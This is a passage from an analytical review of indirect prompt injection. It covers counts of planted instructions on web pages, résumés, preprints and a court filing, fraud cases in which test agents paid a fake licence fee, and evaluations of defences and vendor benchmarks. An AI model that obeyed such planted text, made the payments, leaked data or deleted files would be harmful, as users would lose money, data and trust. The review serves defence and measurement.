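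A simple search for typical phrases mostly turned up articles explaining prompt injection. So after searching for known phrases, the researchers had Gemini judge whether each match belonged to the page's subject or looked out of place, then checked the results by hand. Most of the remaining matches fell into six categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Prank | Invisible text asking assistants to change their tone |
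| Guidance | A request to add relevant context to any summary |
| Search manipulation | A request to promote one business over others |
| Blocking AI readers | A lure to a page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | A request for secrets, apparently the site owner's experiment |
| Destruction | A command to delete all the files on the user's machine |

Google found little sophistication in any category and no significant number of the advanced data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025. But it found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, and expects further growth.

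Google didn't publish a count or a base rate. The 32 percent rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google also didn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. If one snapshot had 2 billion pages and a later one had 3 billion, the number of malicious pages could rise by half with no change in the rate.

### A base rate for web pages

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. They searched 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They got 27,860 matches and kept 12,075 after review. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

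Site operators had written 81 percent of these instructions themselves. Another 18 percent were in material that other people had supplied to the site, such as job advertisements. Only 220 instructions, on 127 pages, came from visitors' comments and similar posts, the closest equivalent to a planted review in the headphone shop.

About 45 percent of the instructions were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends before a page. Software that extracts a page's text usually ignores headers, so most chat assistants would never receive these instructions.

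Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 instructions from two search engines for internet-connected machines, then studied the purposes of all 15,387. An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the rows below add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
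| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these resemble decoy tasks. The most common wording, with 3,504 instances, asks the model for random numbers. Two others, with 2,461 instances combined, ask for a story or an editorial on an unrelated subject. These counts give some support to Zahid and colleagues' claim that distraction attacks are frequently seen, but only in that off-topic requests are frequent among planted instructions. Planted instructions are themselves rare, and the requests for stories and editorials came from at most 14 hosts, so few site owners were responsible for them.

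Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow planted instructions. They took 100 different instructions with the pages that carried them, and asked 13 models to summarise each page, which they supplied in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9 percent of trials when they received plain text, 1.1 percent when they received the page's code, and 0.2 percent when they received the server's entire response. Small open models followed it most often, in 8 percent of plain-text trials. Closed commercial models followed it in 5 of 800 trials across all the formats.

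The low rate for entire responses is partly misleading, because they were often too long for a model to process and produced no usable answer. The plain-text rate may also understate how often models follow the instructions they see, since converting a page to text can remove headers and comments first. Still, people had put these instructions on real websites, and they worked far less often than most attacks that researchers have optimised in laboratories.

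### Cases found by security companies

In the same week as Google's post, the security company Forcepoint described ten live websites with planted instructions. Sewani reports in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that one site had instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to hand over a secret key, and a third to delete what may have been a backup folder. He classes all ten as attacks and suggests that wording shared between sites points to organised tools.

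Some of the instructions look more like jokes or puzzles. One was to write a poem about corn, another was to repeat the word "cows" in summaries, and a third was labelled on its site as one of the "AI funnies". The request for a secret key also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden text that players look for in hacking contests. Shared wording is also weak evidence of coordination, because anyone can copy a well-known phrase. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

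Zscaler, another security company, reported the clearest case of fraud in July 2026. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation site for a programming library. The site's makers filled it with keywords to make it rank highly in searches. Hidden text told AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, and the page offered human visitors the same purchase. Zscaler traced similar sites to ten code repositories from the same source.

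Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so the attack success rate is unknown, and a model that pays once in 20 attempts could have been counted either way. According to SC Media, the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small sum that the site requested, so there is no sign that any agent outside the sandbox paid.

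The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that labeled the copy as the official source. None of the 26 models accepted the copy when the agent could compare it with the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

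Forcepoint and Zscaler both end their posts by advertising their own products, which they say block these attacks. This is a reason to be more cautious about their general claims than about the planted text, which they published in screenshots.

### Hidden text in résumés

Recruitment software increasingly uses language models to sort job applications, which gives applicants a reason to plant text in their résumés. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment company that collaborated on the study and now uses the detectors from it. Their program looked for nearly invisible text, such as text that was tiny or matched its background. They then used a language model to check whether each hidden passage was an attempt at manipulation.

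The program flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 percent of those it checked. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call all of these prompt injections, but more than 90 percent held hidden keywords and no instruction. The keywords included lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. About 140 résumés, or 0.07 percent of all those checked, contained an instruction to the model. Liu and colleagues' definition would exclude the keywords because they are data without an instruction.

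Applicants were hiding keywords well before language models read their résumés. In the dataset with the longest history, the share of résumés flagged was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell back to 0.67 percent by the second half of 2025. The abstract's claim that prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years doesn't fit that decline. In the other dataset, however, the estimated number of flagged résumés kept growing because more people were applying.

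The researchers describe their 1 percent as a lower bound. Manual checks suggest that about 14 percent of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which would make the true figure slightly lower. They also read 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text. But that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent among unflagged résumés, so the detectors could have missed more cases than they caught.

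None of the instructions showed signs of the automated optimisation that Chang, Bao and colleagues used to get text retrieved. Applicants wrote ordinary sentences, often combining several well-known tricks. The data didn't include hiring decisions, so it is unknown whether the instructions helped anyone get an interview.

### Manuscripts and a court filing

Counts for other documents are much smaller. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that contained instructions for AI reviewers. Ten asked only for a positive review, and three asked the model to recommend acceptance. The other five combined such requests or went into more detail, in one case naming four strengths that the reviewer should emphasise. The list shows that some authors tried this, but not how common it is among preprints or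 whether the requests worked. *Publish to Perish* tested one of the requests, and the result was inconclusive.

The evidence from courts is a single case. On 24 July 2026, the plaintiff in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, who was representing himself in Connecticut, filed a motion with tiny white text on a white background that told any AI model to agree with the filing and work towards reversing an earlier decision against him, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines* describes this as apparently the first confirmed attack of its kind on an American court.

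404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that a person noticed the hidden text and that the court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the text could not have worked on the court. It could still have affected the other side's lawyers if they had given the motion to an AI assistant. The plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants scene. In August the court revoked his right to file electronically, according to Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The judge wrote that even if the attempt was a joke, hidden jokes had no place among such serious allegations.

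### From a rate to the chance of exposure

A screening tool reads every résumé it receives, so planted text doesn't have to be selected. If a share *r* of résumés contain hidden text, and they are independent of one another, the probability that a tool meets at least one such résumé among *n* is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 1 percent of résumés contain hidden text, a tool that reads 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of reading at least one with hidden text (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The result depends heavily on what counts as an attack.

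| What the tool might meet | Rate | Chance of at least one in 100 | Number read for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé with any hidden text meant to influence screening | 1% | 63% | 69 |
| Résumé with a hidden instruction | 0.07% | 7% | About 980 |
| Web page with a planted instruction, if pages were picked at random | 0.0008% | 0.08% | About 86,000 |

Real résumés may not be independent. Suppose hidden text appears only in applications for one job in ten, because applicants for those jobs have shared the trick, and that 10 percent of those applications contain it. The overall rate is still 1 percent, but a tool that reads 100 résumés for a single job has only about a 10 percent chance of encountering any hidden text. Exposure also does not necessarily cause harm, because hidden text usually aims to improve one applicant's assessment and may fail.

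The calculation doesn't apply to an assistant that searches the web, because it reads only a few top-ranked pages. Those pages could be safer than average. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites, although some categories, including shopping and job listings, had raised rates even on popular sites. The top results could also be more dangerous than average, since people who plant text to win customers or steal money try to rank highly, as the makers of the fake documentation site did.

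The risk also varies with the question. An assistant that looks up the fake library may find the fraudulent page every time, while one looking for a soup recipe never will. One planted page among the top results for a popular question can reach thousands of people, so the number of planted pages doesn't measure how many people are exposed. To measure exposure, researchers would have to send assistants a realistic set of questions and inspect the pages they opened, which none of these scans did.

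### What the scans miss

Public scans don't cover mailboxes, company documents or the review database behind a shop's assistant. They also miss pages that a server shows only to AI agents. Google has reserved social media for a separate study. A monthly snapshot can miss short-lived text. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions embedded in visible parts of a page's code, and when they checked again about three months later, roughly a third were gone.

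Counts can also miss instructions with unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 percent of the instructions they found tried to replace the model's task entirely, but they had searched for phrases typical of such attempts, which probably accounts for much of that figure. Their search would also miss most text in other languages and any instruction inside an image. The prefilled links that Microsoft traced to 31 companies contained instructions to remember a brand, and a search like this could easily have missed them because they didn't tell assistants to abandon the current task.

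Scans also can't find distractors or false statements, such as the review about the rude courier or the one describing last year's returns policy, because these contain no telltale phrase. In peer review, a search for hidden commands would also miss papers that had been reworded in ways that raise AI reviewers' scores. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which such rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points without changing the papers' scientific content.

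### What the scans count too generously

The totals also include many instructions that few people would call attacks. Besides jokes and experiments, Khodayari and colleagues counted thousands of notices asking AI systems not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text. These fit the definition of prompt injection because they are meant to stop a model from doing what its user asked, but the site's owner may have a good reason for them. Hidden phrases that conference organisers use to catch AI-written reviews would count too.

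Warnings about prompt injection can look like prompt injection. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens an article on the subject by asking AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands quoted below. A scanner looking for text addressed to AI agents could reasonably flag that notice, and a reviewer would then have to decide whether it counts as a planted instruction.

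## Tests of defences

Researchers can also learn what an attack depends on by trying to stop it. If planted text has to pass four steps, blocking any one of them should make the attack fail more often. In the invented shop example, a planted review had about a 4 percent chance of changing the answer to a headphone question. A defence that stopped three-quarters of planted text at any one step would cut that to about 1 percent.

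A useful test of a defence measures its effect on harmless questions and documents as well as on the attack success rate, because a defence can lower that rate without recognising attacks. For example, a filter that discarded half of all passages at random would stop half of the planted ones, but it would also ruin many ordinary answers.

### Stopping text before the retriever sees it

An operator can control who writes to the corpus. If a shop's chatbot reads only pages that employees wrote, a stranger's review can't reach the prompt. Few studies have tested this defence directly. Kaya and colleagues came closest. They wrote a program to find customers' text on shop pages and measured whether it found the text, but they didn't measure how much attacks declined.

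Next, during extraction, software can discard text that a reader wouldn't see. In Li's experiment in Notion, only the model that also had an image of the document ignored the hidden claim. This is some evidence that the approach works, although the experiment changed both the model and how it read the document. Removing all hidden text would also delete speaker notes from legitimate presentations, and neither removing hidden text nor supplying an image removes a planted sentence in ordinary black type.

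### Filtering retrieved passages for commands

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, tested a customer-support chatbot much like the shop's. It had a corpus of 500 documents and passed three passages to the model for each question. They added defences in three layers:

1. Before retrieval, a list of known attack phrases and a small classifier screen the user's message.
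2. After retrieval, a scanner checks each passage for explicit commands, and the software tags every part of the prompt with its source. The system prompt tells the model which sources outrank which.
3. Before the user sees the answer, further checks look for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's assigned role.

The test set had 224 ordinary questions and 284 attacks, of which 184 were direct and 100 indirect. The table gives averages for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A false alarm is an ordinary question that the defence blocked or altered.

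| Defence | Attack success (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 0.0 |
| Message screening | 44.2 | 5.1 |
| Passage scanner and source tags | 51.8 | 1.3 |
| Answer checks | 38.6 | 6.7 |
| Scanner, tags and answer checks | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| All three layers | 11.3 | 4.8 |

The full system added a median delay of 61.2 milliseconds, which few customers would notice. The layers also complemented one another. About 17 percent of attacks would have succeeded if each layer had independently let through the same share as it did alone, but only 11.3 percent did. The abstract's claim that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones is too strong, because the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the combined reduction was 60.1.

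The full system's reported false alarm rate of 4.8 percent is hard to believe. A question that one layer blocks stays blocked when the operator adds another, so the full system should raise at least as many false alarms as the last two layers did without the first, which was 7.4 percent. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the lower figure to fewer injections reaching the answer checks, but they measured false alarms on ordinary questions, which contain no injections. Unless they changed the settings between tests, the true rate is probably higher.

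The sources described in the paper supply 2,240 attacks, including 1,440 paraphrases, but its table lists 2,840. The paper also doesn't specify whether paraphrases of the same attack appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, the classifier had an easier test than it would face in use.

Of the 32 attacks that got past every defence, eight were implicit suggestions in retrieved text, such as a remark at the end of an FAQ entry proposing a different style of answer. The scanner missed these because it looks for explicit commands, and they contained none. A rambling complaint about a courier would pass for the same reason, and a polite request to solve a puzzle might. The researchers used a fixed set of attacks, and defences tested that way often do worse against attackers who adapt.

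### Filtering retrieved passages that mislead

Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, use a different kind of filter, which looks for contradictions. They put a small classifier, the Sieve, in front of a larger model, the Sage. The Sieve reads the question and all the retrieved passages together and estimates whether some passages conflict with the evidence for the right answer. If one passage gives the Burj Khalifa as the world's tallest building and another gives Taipei 101, the Sieve should reject the set. Otherwise the Sage answers, or declines if the passages don't contain an answer.

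The researchers trained the Sieve only on passages with a wrong name or fact in place of the right one. It also recognised passages that denied the right answer and passages that shifted to a misleading subject, so it had probably learned more than one pattern of error.

On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers to 491 questions, while an earlier system that had also learned to decline to answer gave 319. The new system's caution also led to fewer correct answers. Of the 116 questions that the passages did answer, the earlier system attempted 91.4 percent and got 50.9 percent of those right, for 54 correct answers. The new one attempted 86.2 percent and got 46.0 percent of those right, for 46 correct answers. It was also faster, because the large model never ran on sets of passages that the Sieve had rejected.

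An operator can do more than decline to answer a flagged question. Won and colleagues also removed each of the five passages in turn, ran the Sieve again and used a set that it accepted. On 113 flagged questions from ordinary Google searches, accuracy rose from 24.7 to 86.7 percent. The starting figure is puzzling because it is supposed to describe a system that declined to answer. Removing one passage at a time should work only if just one passage is bad. If an attacker has planted two, removing either one leaves the other. If all five are planted and agree, as they might after an attack like PoisonedRAG, there may be no contradiction to detect.

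The Sieve's weakness is the opposite of the command scanner's. It could reject a review that misstates the returns policy if the shop's own page is among the five passages, but it might not reject a puzzle, because a puzzle doesn't contradict the policy. Won and colleagues didn't test planted commands. They treat irrelevant passages as harmless, and report that adding up to three neutral ones made little difference. However, Amiraz and colleagues found that passages without the answer can mislead a model when they are close enough to the subject, so some of the passages counted as neutral may be harmful.

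Detectors that watch the model's attention, such as Attention Tracker, also look for commands rather than errors of fact.

### Marking outside text

Marking leaves the planted text in the prompt but tells the model where it came from. Several methods date from around 2024. StruQ put special separators between instructions and data, and trained the model to respect them. Microsoft's spotlighting marks untrusted input so the model can distinguish it from trusted input, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as one of several layers in Microsoft's defences. "Sandwich" prompting repeated the operator's instructions after the user's message. According to Ahmed and colleagues, this helped modestly but did not address indirect injection.

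Later results depend heavily on the model. In Kaya and colleagues' chatbot tests, putting tags around a retrieved review protected OpenAI's models but made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to follow the review's instructions. Ahmed and colleagues used tags that needed no special training. Together with the passage scanner, these lowered attack success by 19.6 percentage points with few false alarms. But the tags and scanner worked as a single layer, so the results don't separate their effects.

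Their ranking of sources also oddly places retrieved passages above the user, so in the shop a stranger's review would outrank the customer's question. Model developers usually rank the user higher and put tool results at the bottom. Any ranking also depends on accurate source labels, which is one reason for a server to keep its own copy of the conversation.

Marking does little against a false review. In Ahmed and colleagues' scheme, the tag marks the passage as reference material for the model to use, which is what someone who writes a false review would want.

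### Training models to rank instructions by source

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank text from tools. They fine-tuned models on examples of conflicting instructions from different sources, and the models became more resistant to prompt injection. Developers have since added training against automated attackers.

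OpenAI's attacker model, GPT-Red, learns to write injections while another model learns to resist them and still finish its legitimate task. OpenAI reports that in a test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13 percent. How safe a model appears in a test can therefore depend on who attacks it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the results of this training. A system card is a developer's own account of a model's safety tests. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. When users tried to override the operator's instructions directly, Astra resisted 99.99 percent of the time. The figures are impressive, but GPT-Red supplied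 the attacks both in training and in the test, so they partly measure resistance to an attacker Astra had already trained against.

The result was less favourable when OpenAI tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from public competitions in indirect injection run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The attacks used planted text to try to make an agent steal data, destroy it or spend money. Within 15 attempts, an attack succeeded at least once against Astra in an estimated 8.5 percent of cases, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards switched on, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

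Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) also reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes these results. The table compares the two laboratories' figures.

| Model | Laboratory reporting the result | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over single attacks | 0.21 |
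| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0 |

These results suggest that Ahmed and colleagues were too pessimistic when they concluded that a better model lowers attack success only slightly. They based that conclusion on GPT-4o and two small open models, all from 2024 or earlier.

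### Why the laboratories' rates can't be ranked

The two laboratories report different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.0 and 27.0 percent, although both used the same number of attempts and attacks from the same company. They may have used different selections of attacks, settings or versions of the model. Since the results for a single model differ by seven percentage points, small differences between models in the table are meaningless. Even the larger gap between Astra and Opus 5, which appears four times as resistant, needs to be confirmed by testing both models in the same way.

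Attacks are also more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. The success rate against Opus 5 rose tenfold between one attempt and 15. When an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards, as VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February system card. No attacks succeeded against the same model in a restricted coding environment. Reporting only the coding results or only single attempts would have made the model look much safer.

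The reported success rate can depend on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. Suppose they try ten attacks in each of 100 scenarios, and two attacks succeed in each of five scenarios while none succeed in the rest. The success rate is 1 percent per attempt and 5 percent per scenario.

Safeguards outside the model also reduce successful attacks. When Claude Opus 4.8 controlled a browser, attacks succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without these safeguards and 0.5 percent with them, according to VentureBeat's account of the model's system card. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents as a possible solution. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2 percent in similar scenarios.

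The developers also know these attacks well. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote Gray Swan's report on its public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). This cooperation helps them fix weaknesses, but a falling success rate for Gray Swan's attacks could partly reflect familiarity with them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working product. The tests put the planted text where the agent will read it, so they mostly measure the last of the four steps.

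None of these tests measures whether an irrelevant or false passage makes an answer worse. A model could resist every command in Gray Swan's collection and still give the headphone customer last year's returns policy.

### Training against distraction

Models can also be trained to resist distraction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained models on a fixed collection of decoy tasks, which recovered much of the lost accuracy in some of them. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead had a model keep generating new distractions to train on.

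The model plays two roles in turn. As the Reasoner it tries a mathematics problem eight times. As the Adversary it writes two misleading hints, and the Reasoner then tries the problem eight more times with each hint in the prompt. The Adversary's reward for a hint is

R = p(q) − p(q, h)

where p(q) is the share of correct answers without the hint and p(q, h) is the share with it. If the Reasoner solves a problem seven times out of eight alone and three times out of eight with a hint, the hint earns 0.5. A hint can't earn much on a problem that the model usually gets wrong anyway. The Reasoner meanwhile earns its reward for correct answers with and without hints, so both roles improve together.

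The researchers then measured how much accuracy a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost when they added distracting text to three sets of questions.

| Test | Loss before training (points) | Loss after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSMIR | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU-Perturb | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA-Perturb | 19.03 | 16.21 |
| Average | 10.46 | 8.06 |

The training nearly halved the loss on one test and had no effect on another. The comparison did not include a model given the same amount of ordinary mathematics training, so the hints may not account for all of the improvement. Three other training methods that gave models helpful hints slightly raised the average loss, which is consistent with the idea that models learn to rely on or disregard the text around a problem.

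Ordinary performance improved, with average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rising from 47.8 to 58.0 percent without any hints. A standard method with the same training budget reached 52.1 percent. Hints that kept changing worked better than a fixed set, even one written by a stronger model. Whoever trains the model has to generate 24 attempts at each problem instead of eight. A company that rents a closed model can't do this training itself.

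Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points. But the researchers tested distracting hints and irrelevant text, not planted commands, so these results don't show that the trained model would refuse to solve a stranger's puzzle.

### Limiting what the assistant may do

The last kind of defence limits the damage if planted text takes control of the model. A simple version makes the assistant ask the user before it takes important actions. OpenAI's confirmation policy for its agents lists actions that need the user's approval, such as purchases and certain messages.

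OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with many ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent and all unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent. Astra made fewer mistakes to begin with, and its rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. Its data leak rate was 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it. The results don't show how often the agent interrupted its user, which is the main drawback of such a policy.

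The difficulty came from confusing tasks rather than planted commands, so this wasn't a test of prompt injection. The policy is also an instruction to the model, and a model that obeys planted text might ignore the policy.

Software outside the model can enforce stricter limits. Microsoft's FIDES system uses information-flow control, in which a program tracks where each piece of data came from and which actions it may influence. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the week's customer e-mails, and one e-mail tells the assistant to send the supplier prices to an outside address. The program can refuse to send anything to an address that came from a customer's e-mail, even if the model tries to follow the instruction. CaMeL (2025) takes a related approach, separating planning from the reading of untrusted data so that the e-mails can't add a step to a plan the assistant made before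 opening them.

Such rules are certain to block an action if the labels are right and the rules cover it. They also block some legitimate requests. For example, an employee may want the assistant to reply to whatever address a customer gives in an e-mail, which the rule forbids.

A planted e-mail can't send the prices anywhere, but it can still make the assistant misreport the week's complaints in its summary. Limits on the assistant's actions can't prevent this.

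### The same defences against three reviews

The table shows how each defence handles three reviews in the shop's corpus. One contains a request for the assistant to solve a puzzle, one contains a false statement about the returns policy, and one is a rambling account of the courier. Few researchers have tested a defence against more than one of these, so many of the entries are inferences from how the defence works.

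| Defence | Puzzle request | False returns policy | Rambling complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping reviews out of the corpus | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Removing hidden text | Only if hidden | Only if hidden | Only if hidden |
| Scanning passages for commands | If the wording is familiar | No effect | No effect |
| Won and colleagues' contradiction filter | Probably no effect | Often stops it if a true passage is present | Probably no effect |
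| Marking outside text | Varies by model | Little effect | Little effect |
| Training to rank instructions | Usually works in recent models | Little effect | Little effect |
| Training against distraction | Not tested | May help | Helps on some tests |
| Limiting actions | Blocks harmful actions, but not a solved puzzle | No effect | No effect |

Excluding reviews is the only defence in the table that works in every column, but it also discards what honest customers wrote. Checks on the finished answer are not an adequate substitute. Ahmed and colleagues check for leaked instructions, harmful content and a change of role, so a polite reply that gives the wrong deadline for returning headphones would probably pass.
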